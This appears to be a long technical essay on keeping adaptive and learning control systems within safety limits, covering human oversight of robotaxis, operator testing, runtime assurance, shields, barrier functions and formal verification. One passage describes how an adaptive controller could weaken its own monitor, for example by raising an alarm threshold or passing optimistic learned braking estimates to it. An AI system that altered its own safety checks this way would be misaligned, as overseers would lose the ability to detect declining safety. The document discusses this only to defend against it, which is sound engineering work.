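In Austin, the vehicle had stopped correctly, and a person's answer released it. Designers therefore have to decide which limits a human answer may lift. Even when the person is reliable and the machine is uncertain, the result of letting the person overrule the machine depends on how likely the danger was before anyone answered.

Suppose a vehicle's software estimates a 90% chance that a bus is loading children, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 such encounters, 900 buses are loading, and agents wrongly answer "No" for 18 of them. Agents correctly answer "No" for 98 of the other 100. So of the 116 vehicles that receive a "No", 18, or about 16%, are facing a bus that is loading children. If the software had started from a 10% chance, a "No" would be wrong only about 0.2% of the time. These figures are invented, but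 they show why software should combine a person's answer with its own evidence instead of relying on either alone.

When wrongly lifting a limit could kill someone and keeping it causes only a short delay, a person should be able to tell the vehicle to stop but not to go. The limit would stay in force until the vehicle's own sensors showed that the danger had passed. If the vehicle is waiting for a bus to load, that usually takes no more than a few minutes. Where waiting is also dangerous, as when the vehicle blocks an ambulance, the designer could let a person lift the limit if the sensors show nothing that contradicts that person's judgment, or could require a second person to agree. The chance that both people are wrong is higher than the product of their error rates, because they see the same picture and may misread it in the same way. Any permission should cover only the situation in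 question and expire within seconds.

A person whose answer can lift a safety limit is part of the control system. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that a case can be made for classifying a robotaxi as partly automated, with a person sharing responsibility for the driving, during the tens of seconds when it asks for help. Waymo disputes that its agents drive. The agent's error rate belongs in the safety analysis whether or not the law treats the agent as a driver.

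### Attention and trust

People who monitor reliable automation tend to check it less, a habit known as complacency. The operators who got used to accepting drones' proposals are an example. Recent experiments suggest that neither a scare nor experience with the system reliably stops it.

In *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), people used driving automation that failed twice. Their trust fell after the first failure. Ten seconds after the second failure ended, their trust was already rising significantly, and it kept rising as the automation worked normally. The groups had only 20 people each, and trust is not the same as watching the road. Still, a manager should not expect an incident to keep operators alert a month later.

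A system that adapts can also become more or less reliable without warning. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which the automation's reliability changed and participants received immediate feedback on their own performance. The automation's initial reliability affected their trust, but their trust did not follow the later changes. Their performance did follow them, and was better when the automation was more reliable. This suggests that people make more mistakes when the automation does, which is a problem for anyone relying on them as an independent check.

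Advice can make people worse at a task, so adding a recommendation to an operator's screen may do harm. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites earlier research in which people could do worse with an aid than without one if the aid was right less than about 70 to 75% of the time. People may keep using a poor aid because it saves them effort. That range is not a suitable target for a safety task, where even an aid that is right 99% of the time may be wrong too often.

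People can be present without paying attention, so whether they notice errors is more convincing evidence of attention than a check that they are present. Some cars monitor the driver by measuring force on the steering wheel, but *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers can defeat this by placing an object on the wheel. Control room operators who must press a button every ten minutes can also do so without paying attention.

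Interiano describes 12-hour shifts at Aurora, with breaks away from the workstation and a system for reporting fatigue. Tesla's letter to Markey describes about 7.5 hours of active work per shift, software that detects inattention, and random audits of help requests. Agents with gaps in their knowledge leave active duty for coaching. Waymo retrains its agents every six months. These precautions are sensible, but neither Aurora nor Tesla gives an error rate, which would show whether the precautions work.

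### When involving a person helps

If a person's performance varies with circumstances, the system could take that into account in deciding whether to involve them. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, built a model that does this for software collecting data from sensors at renewable power plants. When someone connects new sensors, the software needs another computer to process the data, and it can add one in two ways:

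- **Automatically.** This is quick and raises capacity by 80 requests a second.
- **Through an operator.** This takes longer but raises capacity by 150 requests a second, because a person can also redistribute the existing sensors. If the operator fails, the software adds the computer automatically.

The operator must be on site and free. The model then calculates the chance of success from the operator's stress, on a scale from 0 to 10, and training, from 0 to 1:

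chance of success = training factor × (10 − stress) ÷ 10

The training factor is 1 for training scores above 0.8, equal to the score between 0.4 and 0.8, and a third of the score below 0.4. An operator with a training score of 0.7 and a stress of 2 has a 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% chance of success. At a stress of 6, the chance falls to 28%.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the automatic method takes 10 seconds, the operator takes 50, and the goal is to handle as many extra requests as possible in 200 seconds. The automatic method handles 80 extra requests per second for the remaining 190 seconds, or 15,200 in total. A successful operator handles 150 per second for 150 seconds, or 22,500. If the operator fails, the automatic method starts 50 seconds late and handles 80 × 140 = 11,200. Asking the operator is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 35%, so the software should ask the operator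 whose stress is 2 but not the one whose stress is 6.

The full model also counts running costs and uses a program called a model checker to find the best achievable result for each combination of training and stress. Asking the operator first was the better option in about 45% of the combinations, and never when training was below 0.4. On the paper's scale of overall benefit, automation alone averaged 112.75, always asking the operator first averaged 114.66, and choosing the better option each time averaged 118.17, about 4.8% more than automation alone. The paper's figure is higher, at 7.94%, because it averages the gap between the better and worse option in each case.

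Cámara and colleagues assumed the values for training and stress and did not test the model on people, so the percentages are weak evidence about real operators. The method is still useful because it makes designers state how well a person must perform to justify the delay of asking them. In the model, an operator who fails only wastes time, but the agent in Austin gave an answer that was worse than no answer. A version for safety work therefore needs separate probabilities for a correct answer, no answer and a harmful answer, and engineers should measure those probabilities.

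### A test procedure

Engineers can measure those probabilities before the system enters service and repeat the measurements afterwards. The numbers in this procedure are illustrative.

1. **Write the requirement.** For example, staff must answer 99% of requests within 60 seconds, even during the worst event the company plans for, and must accept fewer than 5% of dangerous proposals. The requirement should also state what the system does when no answer arrives.

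2. **Run a surge drill.** Engineers replay a blackout, flood or sensor fault that makes many machines ask for help at once, using the staff who would really be on duty, including on a night shift. They increase the load until answers take too long, and record the load at which this happens. The drill should include the emergency telephone line and the manager who can suspend the service. If requests pass a set level, the manager should suspend the service without waiting to see whether the queue clears.

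3. **Take the people away.** Engineers cut the connection, slow it down, and then leave it working while nobody answers. A system may handle the first case well but not the last, because a working connection gives it no sign that help isn't coming. Each time, the system should reach a safe state, and a live traffic lane does not count as one.

4. **Plant wrong proposals.** Engineers insert proposals that they know are dangerous into the ordinary stream, with software that blocks the action if someone accepts it. Most should be difficult, since automation tends to fail on difficult cases. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes a ship-steering experiment that followed this principle by making the automated advice wrong more often on harder problems. Engineers should also plant proposals that look odd but are correct, because an operator who rejects everything would otherwise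 get a perfect score.

5. **Change the reliability without warning.** *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* provides a design to copy. People classified ships with help from automation that was right either 90% or 60% of the time for the first 40 decisions, then 75% of the time, and nobody told them about the change. A plant can do the same in a simulator to find out how long operators take to notice that a retrained model has become worse.

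6. **Compare conditions.** Engineers repeat the measurements at the beginning and end of a shift, and during a surge.

The results might look like this:

| Measure | Ordinary shift | Last hour of shift | Surge drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time within which 99% of answers arrived | 25 seconds | 40 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Dangerous proposals accepted | 2 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Correct proposals rejected | 1 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

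The surge result clearly fails the requirement. The difference between 2 and 6 accepted proposals could easily be chance, so the engineers need more trials before they blame fatigue. Even if operators catch 60 out of 60 planted errors, they could still be missing as many as about 5% of errors, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 planted errors without a miss. A team of 20 could share them, at 15 each, but the combined figure might not reveal that one person misses far more than the others.

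Planted errors also make operators more alert, because they see more errors than usual. The measured rate is therefore likely to be better than the real one, especially if real errors come months apart. Engineers can reduce this effect by spreading the tests over many weeks. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. Managers should not punish a miss, or people will protect themselves by rejecting anything unusual, which will show up in the last row of the table.

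If people fail the tests, more training may make them more accurate, but it won't give them enough time to do the job. The engineers should first try to reduce the number of requests, let the system wait safely for longer, or remove the person's power to lift the limit. They should then repeat the tests, both after that change and whenever the fleet grows, the staffing changes or a new model changes the system's requests. In the invented queue, 70 agents can keep up with about 770 vehicles that each send a request every five minutes, so a company could pass the drill with 700 vehicles and fail it a year later with 1,000, even if nothing else had changed.

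## Enforcing the limits during operation

A machine can break a limit before an operator can read an alarm, so enforcement usually has to be automatic. The learning program is poorly suited to enforcing the limits because nobody has fully verified it and its rules may change as it runs. Engineers instead place a simpler, verified mechanism between the program and the equipment. In this arrangement, called runtime assurance, the unverified program stays in control only while a verified fallback controller could still keep the system safe.

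### What happens in each cycle

Suppose a learning program drives a shuttle towards a closed barrier. Several times a second, the runtime assurance system goes through the same steps:

1. The unverified controller proposes a command, such as a gentle acceleration.
2. The monitor reads the shuttle's position and speed, and calculates the worst position and speed that could result by the next check.
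3. The switching rule compares that result with what the fallback controller can do. If the fallback could still stop the shuttle before the barrier, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it could not, the switch discards the command and the fallback controller brakes until the shuttle reaches a safe state.
5. When a release condition holds, the switch returns control to the learning program.

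The monitor does not check whether a command is useful. A shuttle that circles the same block all day without picking up passengers passes every check, so people have to notice the problem.

The switch also has to act before the shuttle breaks the limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. The car has not hit the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to check whether the shuttle can still be kept within the limit, which is a stricter test than whether it is within the limit now.

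### From Simplex to an aviation standard

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the design to 1998, when Seto and colleagues proposed the "Simplex architecture" as a safe way to upgrade control software while it is running. A system that upgrades itself poses a similar problem.

Lui Sha, who applied Simplex to aerospace in 2001, later explained the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list within a time limit, but not add, delete or alter items. Checking whether the list is in order is easy. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the result is always correct and usually quick.

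A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. Simplex therefore checks only whether the fallback could recover after the command is carried out. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight control software was new and complex. Its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been flying for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

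Work on preventing fighter jets from hitting the ground later led to a standard. According to Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, the US Federal Aviation Administration saw that work as a route to certifying autonomous aircraft, and the standards body ASTM published F3269-17 in October 2017. The second edition, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), was still active in 2026, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue of standards.

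F3269-21 describes four kinds of verified component that surround the unverified one: an input manager that checks incoming data for consistency, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more fallback controllers, which it calls recovery functions. Designers set bounds that the aircraft must stay within, then derive from them an earlier threshold that triggers a fallback controller. Crossing a bound, unlike crossing the threshold, counts as a failure of the whole arrangement.

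Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor and fallback need the same level of assurance that the unverified function would have needed. That standard now applies to simpler software. Every operating condition also needs a monitor that can detect trouble and a fallback that can deal with it. Where either is missing, designers must add it or forbid operation in that condition.

Under the 2021 edition, manufacturers can upgrade the unverified function after certification with few changes to the approval. One of its examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with the human pilot as a second fallback. ASTM developed the standard for unmanned aircraft, though it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and aviation ground systems. A water company can use the same architecture, but it would still have to meet its own industry's standards.

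### Deriving a switching rule

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its brakes slow it at 5 metres per second squared, but they take 0.5 seconds to act. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the motor can accelerate the shuttle by up to 2 metres per second squared.

A simple estimate adds 10 metres for the delay to 40 metres for braking, which gives 50 metres. This is the distance the shuttle needs if the fallback takes over immediately. But if the monitor lets the learning program continue, the next chance to switch comes 0.1 seconds later, when the shuttle may be closer and faster. The monitor has to allow for that last cycle:

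| Stage | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| One more cycle, speeding up to 20.2 m/s | 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² | 2.0 m |
| Delay before the brakes act | 20.2 × 0.5 | 10.1 m |
| Braking to a stop | 20.2² ÷ (2 × 5) | 40.8 m |
| Total | | 52.9 m |

At 20 metres per second, the fallback must therefore take over while at least 52.9 metres remain, so the monitor may allow another cycle only if at least that distance is left. In practice, engineers would round this figure up and add the position sensor's error.

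The missing 2.9 metres can cause a crash. Suppose the monitor uses the 50-metre rule and the barrier is 50.5 metres away at one check. The learning program keeps control and accelerates. At the next check, the barrier is 48.5 metres away, but the shuttle now needs 50.9 metres to stop. It hits the barrier at about 4.9 metres per second (18 km/h), even though the brakes work perfectly and the monitor follows its rule.

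Under the 52.9-metre rule, passing a check guarantees that the shuttle will still have room to stop at the next one. If it fails that next check, the fallback takes over with enough room to stop it. The same reasoning applies at every later check, with the distance recalculated for the current speed, so the guarantee covers the whole journey.

The calculation assumes that the motor stops accelerating the shuttle as soon as the fallback takes over. If it kept accelerating until the brakes acted, the shuttle would need 57.3 metres. The switch should therefore cut the motor's power directly.

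A formula is enough for a straight road and a stationary barrier. An aircraft above mountains has too many possible positions and speeds for one formula, so the monitor simulates the fallback's manoeuvre from the position that the proposed command would produce. Hobbs and colleagues point out that, with this approach, an unverified program can also generate escape routes. Verified software checks each route, and if no new one passes, the system follows the last one that did. But simulations need a good model, and their errors can grow as the route gets longer.

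### Returning control

If the learning program regains control as soon as the shuttle passes the check, the system may switch between the program and the brakes several times a second. Once the brakes are working, 0.1 seconds of braking from 20 metres per second shortens the required distance by about 2.3 metres, while the shuttle travels only 2 metres. A shuttle that was exactly at the threshold then passes the check with 0.3 metres to spare. The learning program accelerates again, the shuttle fails the next check, and the brakes come back on.

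Engineers call this chatter. It can wear out equipment and interrupt its work, and it is unpleasant for passengers. As with the visibility limit, engineers can prevent it by setting a separate threshold for returning control, such as 10 metres more than the shuttle needs. They could also require the fallback to stay in control for a minimum time.

Whether a person should approve the return of control depends on why it was taken away. The automatic system that prevents fighter jets from hitting the ground gives control back as soon as the aircraft is clear, because the pilot may need it immediately. In the cooling trials, staff had to flip a switch before the learning program could resume. This was sensible because the plant could safely run on its old controller, and a program that had broken a limit because of a bad sensor would probably do so again.

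### Shields

Simplex checks the controller's proposed command. A shield can instead remove unsafe choices before a learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, picks one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the idea to Alshiekh and colleagues in 2018 and also uses "shield" for software that corrects an action after the agent picks it. If the agent chooses from a list, the shield can be an action mask, which marks each choice as available or unavailable.

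A warehouse robot beside the edge of a loading dock can drive along the edge, go around, or wait. Engineers use a model of how the robot moves to calculate the chance that each choice leads to a fall, assuming the robot then behaves as carefully as possible. If the chances are 4%, 0.5% and zero, and the limit is 1%, the shield removes the first choice. The robot can learn any preference between the other two.

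A limit on each decision may be too weak, because small risks add up. If the robot takes the 0.5% risk 100 times, the chance of at least one fall is about 39%. Engineers should therefore set the limit for a whole shift or task and reduce the remaining allowance each time the robot takes a risk.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) notes that most shields assume the probabilities of moving between states are already known, which is seldom true in practice. The paper's shield uses a range for each probability and allows only behaviour that is safe throughout the range. Suppose the robot has crossed a wet patch 100 times without slipping. As with the planted errors in operator tests, it takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, so a shield with a 1% limit should keep the patch closed for now. The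 robot would have to make the other 200 crossings somewhere a slip does no harm.

Other shields learn to estimate the danger. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on the accuracy of its "backup critic", a learned estimate that may be poor early in training. A buyer should find out whether a shield's model came from verified engineering data or from the same kind of learning that the shield is supposed to control.

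### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function restricts how fast a system may approach a limit. The system may move quickly when it is far from the limit, but has to slow down as it gets closer. For a system that checks once per cycle, the rule can be:

next margin ≥ (1 − permitted share) × current margin

Suppose the air in a server room must stay at or below 30°C, the reading is 28°C, and the system may use 20% of the remaining margin in each cycle. The margin is 2°C, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.4°C, to 28.4°C. If it does, the margin is then 1.6°C and the following reading may be at most 28.72°C. The permitted rise keeps shrinking, so the temperature can get very close to 30°C but never exceed it.

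The filter applies this rule by choosing the permitted command closest to the one the learning program proposed. Suppose slowing the fans by 10 percentage points raises the next reading by 0.2°C. If the learning program proposes slowing them by 30 points, the reading would be 28.6°C, so the filter slows them by 20 points instead. This is gentler than handing control to a fallback. Hobbs and colleagues give the continuous version of the rule, in which the permitted speed of approach falls to zero at the limit.

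People have to choose the share. At 50%, the next reading could be as high as 29°C, which gives the learning program more freedom but leads to sharper corrections near the limit. At 5%, it could reach only 28.1°C, and the filter would interfere with many harmless commands.

The margin also has to be something the command can affect immediately. The shuttle's brakes change its speed first and its position only later, so the distance that would be left after stopping is a better margin than the current distance to the barrier. Even then, there may be no command that satisfies the rule, for example if all the fans are already at full speed. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists a fallback as one of a filter's requirements, along with up-to-date readings, justified bounds on their errors, and corrections the equipment can carry out.

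### Why the controller can change

The 52.9-metre rule depends on the shuttle's speed, distance, delay, braking and acceleration, not on the learning program. If the program retrains overnight, it may propose quite different commands, but the monitor checks them in the same way and the fallback brakes just as hard. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the monitor and fallback again each time the program changes. This is the main advantage of runtime assurance for a system that adapts while running.

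But the controller must not be able to change the values the rule assumes. If an adaptation raised the motor's maximum acceleration from 2 to 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle would need 53.4 metres to stop, and the old rule could let it overshoot by half a metre. The acceleration limit must be enforced in the motor or in verified software.

Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switch, the simple controller runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the designers have planned for. Engineers have to prove these properties before the system enters service.

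Safety is also all that the guarantee covers. A badly retrained program could trigger the fallback every few minutes, leaving passengers safe but late.

### When the guarantee fails

The most obvious danger is a wrong physical model. If rain halves the shuttle's braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs 93.7 metres to stop instead of 52.9. With the dry-road rule, it could reach the barrier at 14.3 metres per second (51 km/h). A barrier function can fail less noticeably. If sunlight warms the server room by an extra 0.1°C per cycle that the filter's model omits, and the learning program always uses the whole permitted rise, the temperature will pass the limit and settle at 30.5°C. If engineers know the largest such disturbance, they can subtract it from the permitted rise, which allows a predicted rise of only 0.3°C at 28°C.

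If the monitor and the controller share a sensor, one fault can cause errors in both. If the shared position reading puts the barrier 5 metres too far away, the shuttle can overshoot by 5 metres while every check passes. Running the monitor on separate software gives little protection against a fault in the sensor itself, such as a dirty camera lens. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can repeat the planner's mistake if they share a corrupted camera feed or map.

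The fallback may also have no safe state within reach. If a truck has to leave traffic before stopping, the monitor has to check that the truck can still reach the next hard shoulder, and the truck should not enter a stretch of road where it couldn't.

Even a good fallback can become unavailable or less effective after repeated use. Suppose a cooling plant's fallback starts a second chiller, the temperature falls, and the learning program regains control and turns the chiller off. If the plant limits how often chillers may start, the fallback may be unable to restart that chiller when the temperature rises again. Repeated hard braking can similarly overheat a vehicle's brakes, so that they no longer deliver the deceleration specified in the rule. The condition for returning control to the learning program should therefore require that the fallback is ready to act again.

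An adaptive system creates a further problem if it can alter the monitor. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that raising an alarm threshold just to reduce interventions can hide declining safety. Raising the threshold would also reduce the penalties of a program penalized for each intervention, so the threshold should be a setting the program can never change. The paper also calls for checking the controller, monitor and fallback together whenever anyone changes one of them. These checks should cover detection errors, response delays and whether recovery is still possible.

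Learned estimates can change the monitor less visibly. If the shuttle learns that its brakes can decelerate it at 6 metres per second squared on a certain road, and passes this figure to the monitor, the required distance falls to 46.1 metres. If the true figure is still 5, the shuttle could overshoot by almost 7 metres. A cautious designer would let a learned estimate lengthen the required distance but never shorten it.

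### Evidence from aircraft

The best-known example in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, supervises human pilots. It compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn. As Hobbs and colleagues describe, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. During the fall, the instructor saw the danger and correctly called three times for the student to recover, but could only talk to the student, who was unable to respond. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

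Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and states that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Both organisations helped develop the system, and neither count includes needless recoveries or crashes the system failed to prevent. The Arizona case is still convincing, because an unconscious pilot had little chance of recovering in time. The system remains in use, as the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows.

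This is strong evidence that a monitor with one fixed manoeuvre can save lives, but weaker evidence of how well such a monitor would contain a learning program, which might fly close to the boundary far more often than a trained pilot does.

Collins Aerospace tested runtime assurance on a neural network that helped steer a taxiing aircraft. The network estimated from camera images how far the aircraft was from the centre line. According to *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), three monitors made the same estimate, one from satellite positioning, one from conventional image processing and one from the aircraft's measured acceleration. The system selected the monitor with the highest confidence at each moment. A fourth monitor checked whether the network's images resembled its training data. The result helped determine when the aircraft could recover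 from an intervention.

The system could command the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down is useful because it gives the network and monitors more time to improve their estimates and shortens the stopping distance. In the shuttle example, halving the speed to 10 metres per second cuts the required distance from 52.9 to 16.5 metres.

The team trained the network badly to provoke errors. One version learned only from morning images and then had to steer at 4 pm, and another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Because the team chose these failures, the tests do not give a failure rate. Cofer also raises the harder question of whether engineers can always make the monitors and fallback simpler to verify than the network. Conventional methods can measure distance from a painted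 line fairly easily, but they cannot easily recognise a child behind a parked car, so a monitor for that task might need a neural network of its own.

### Train protection

Railways have long kept driving separate from protection. On a line with automatic train operation, one system controls when the train accelerates, coasts and stops at a platform. A separate system, automatic train protection, receives the speed limit and the point that the train may not pass. It continually calculates the braking distance and applies the emergency brake if the train goes too fast or gets too close to that point. London's Victoria line has used automatic driving under separate protection since it opened in 1968.

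The calculation resembles the shuttle's, but the brakes are much weaker. Suppose a train travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), its emergency brake takes 2 seconds to act, and engineers can guarantee a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared. The train travels 50 metres before the brake acts and another 391 while braking, or 441 in total. On clean, dry rails, the brakes might achieve 1.2 metres per second squared, and the train would stop in 310 metres. The protection system has to use the guaranteed figure, so on most days it makes the train start braking about 130 metres earlier than necessary.

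An automatic driver should brake early enough to stay clear of the protection system's limit. It could learn to drive more smoothly or economically without any change to the protection system, as long as it could not alter the train's braking data, the speed limits or the measured position. Wet leaves on the rails remain a danger because they can reduce braking below the guaranteed level. Decades of service support separating driving from protection, though most automatic trains have followed fixed programs rather than ones that rewrite their own rules.

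### Experiments with learning agents

Recent experiments have tested shields and filters on learning programs, mostly in simulation. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents crossed a grid with slippery ground and lava. Agents with a shield scored well early in training and made few fatal slips. An agent without one eventually reached a reasonable score but kept slipping into the lava, which someone looking only at its score would have missed. In a second grid, where an opponent chased the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to escape.

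*RECREG* (2026) tested a shield that learns about its surroundings from data, and found that it reliably reduced violations while the agent still performed well. This is a weaker result than preventing violations, but it may be the most a learned shield can achieve in a complicated setting.

Filters can achieve very high safety rates when the controller trains with them. In *FAITH* (2026), controllers that trained through a fixed, learned filter had safety rates of 99.98% and 100% in two environments. A controller with no filter had a rate of about 22%, but this was in a separate test, so the gap does not measure the filter's effect. Even a rate of 99.98% would be poor for a hazardous plant if it meant two unsafe runs in every 10,000.

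*Towards Safe World Models* recommends against using the single label "safe" for all such results. A proof about a simplified model, a guarantee against disturbances up to a stated size, and a successful hardware test support different claims. A supplier of a "safety filter" should state which of these it has and what conditions each covers.

### The cost of needless interventions

A monitor that intervenes too often can do harm. Suppose a fleet of shuttles faces one real collision risk in every 10,000 hours, and the monitor also brakes needlessly once every 100 hours. That is 100 needless stops for each collision prevented. If one hard stop in 1,000 injures a standing passenger, needless braking causes an average of 0.1 injuries per collision prevented, which is probably acceptable. With one needless stop per hour, the average rises to ten, and the monitor may do more harm than good.

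People may also switch off a system that annoys them. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot warned that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. To define interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to set a threshold 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. An automatic recovery that starts after this threshold does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

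Larger safety margins make the shuttle brake earlier. Allowing for the last monitoring cycle adds only 2.9 metres, or about 0.15 seconds at 20 metres per second. Assuming a wet road every day would make it brake 41 metres earlier still, or about two seconds. A separate, verified rain sensor could avoid most of that extra distance, provided that the monitor treats the road as wet whenever the sensor fails.

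Training can also reduce interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that trained with the same filter they used afterwards, so they learned to avoid commands that the filter would override. The filter has to stay in place after training because the robot may have learned to depend on it. *Who Improves the Robot?* says that frequent corrections can hide an unsafe controller, and recommends logging both the command the controller proposed and the one the equipment carried out. If the fallback takes over twice a week in January and twice a day in June, the learning program has become worse or conditions have changed, even if the plant's safety record is still perfect.

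Runtime assurance also adds parts that can fail, requires more testing, and gives intruders more ways to attack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller can do the job or where ordinary testing gives enough confidence. If a learning program saves a plant 1% of its energy, the monitor, the fallback and their upkeep may cost more than the energy saved.

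## Verifying the limits before the system enters service

Runtime assurance works only if the monitor and fallback controller can handle whatever the adaptive system later does. Engineers must show this before the system enters service, when many of its later versions do not exist yet.

### The claim

The claim is that the limit holds for every permitted adaptation and every expected condition. Take a storm-water tank under a city street. Rain flows in, pumps empty it, and a learning program chooses the pump speed to save electricity. If the water rises above 4 metres, the street floods. With A for the adaptation space and C for the set of expected conditions, the claim is:

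for every a in A, every c in C and every time t: level(a, c, t) ≤ 4.0 m

Each a is a sequence of changes, because the program may adapt many times during a storm. If it chooses among four pump speeds every hour, there are about 280 trillion possible sequences in a day. A thousand successful tests would cover almost none of them, and a single sequence that caused a flood would disprove the claim.

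Systems that adapt while running are awkward for industries that approve a finished product. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* that a system that modifies its behaviour at runtime contradicts aviation certification guidelines in many ways. Engineers can often avoid this problem by verifying the part that enforces the limit, which stays the same, instead of every form the learning program might take.

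### Computing every state the system could enter

Reachability analysis computes all the states a system could enter from a given start. Suppose the tank holds between 3.0 and 3.2 metres of water. The storm raises the level by 0.2 to 0.3 metres an hour, and the pumps lower it by 0.1 to 0.4 metres an hour, depending on the speed the program chooses. The highest possible level after an hour combines the highest start, the heaviest inflow and the slowest pumping: 3.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 3.4 metres. The lowest is 3.0 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 2.8 metres. Repeating the calculation gives:

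| Hours | Lowest possible level | Highest possible level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 m | 3.2 m |
| 1 | 2.8 m | 3.4 m |
| 2 | 2.6 m | 3.6 m |
| 3 | 2.4 m | 3.8 m |
| 4 | 2.2 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 | 2.0 m | 4.2 m |

The street is safe for four hours whatever the program does, but it could flood by the fifth. A verified fallback could check the water level every hour and run the pumps at full speed whenever the level is above 3.5 metres. If the level is at or below 3.5 metres, it can reach at most 3.7 metres by the next check. If it is above 3.5 metres, it falls by at least 0.1 metres because full pumping outpaces the heaviest inflow. The water therefore never rises above 3.7 metres, however long the storm lasts.

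This second argument is a formal proof. Like the shuttle's stopping rule, it does not depend on the learning program, so it still holds after retraining. But it covers only the stated conditions. If a storm brings in 0.5 metres of water an hour, the level rises even at full pumping. The proof also doesn't rule out the pumps running the tank dry, which needs its own limit and check.

A computed range that stays within the limit proves that the limit holds, but one that crosses it may be a false alarm. The table, for example, assumes that the heaviest rain can coincide with the slowest pumping, which may never happen. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) describes how precise calculations for road vehicles take a lot of computing, while faster ones often overestimate the risk and make the vehicle too cautious. For aircraft, Baheri and colleagues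 propose doing the slow calculation on the ground and storing the results in tables, which typically cover the next 5 to 20 seconds.

A guarantee may also expire. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents a method that alters a learned controller until no path from the stated starting states enters the unsafe region. The guarantee lasts for a set number of control steps, or for all time if the analysis has no time limit. A buyer should ask which starting states and how many steps the guarantee covers.

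### Steering in fog nobody drove through

When there is no simple fallback, for example because only a camera can detect the danger, engineers have to verify the learned part itself. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, did this for four small steering networks in a driving simulator, two on a highway and two on a city road. On each road, one network had trained only in clear conditions and the other in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The car drove at a constant 20 mph (32 km/h) and could drift 0.67 metres from the centre of its lane before part of it crossed the line.

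At many points along each road, the researchers took one picture in clear conditions and another from the same position in conditions such as fog. Blending the two gives every strength of fog from none to full. They used bound propagation, which passes the whole range of pictures through the network's layers and calculates a range that contains every possible steering output. A network passed if its average steering error along the road stayed below the amount that would use up the 0.67-metre margin in 1.85 seconds.

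The calculation let the strength differ at every point. The city road had 133 points, so testing even ten strengths at each would take 10¹³³ drives. The calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

Twelve of the 16 cases involved fog, night or low sun. The calculation approved five of these, and the car stayed in its lane in all five. It rejected the other seven, and the car left its lane in five of them. In the remaining two rejected cases, the car drove acceptably in uniform fog or darkness, but the researchers found patterns of varying strength that pushed the average error past the tolerance. They have not yet tested the car's driving under those patterns.

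Checking only the full-strength condition would have been misleading. For one network on the city road, the calculated error was 37% of the tolerance in full low sun but 187% at 60% strength. Ghalan and colleagues use this peak to explain why the car left its lane on every lap. The explanation seems incomplete, because those laps were at full strength, where the calculated error was well within tolerance. The average over the whole road may have hidden a large error on one bend, so it is not a sufficient pass criterion. The 1.85 seconds came from the highway laps, so the perfect agreement there is less impressive.

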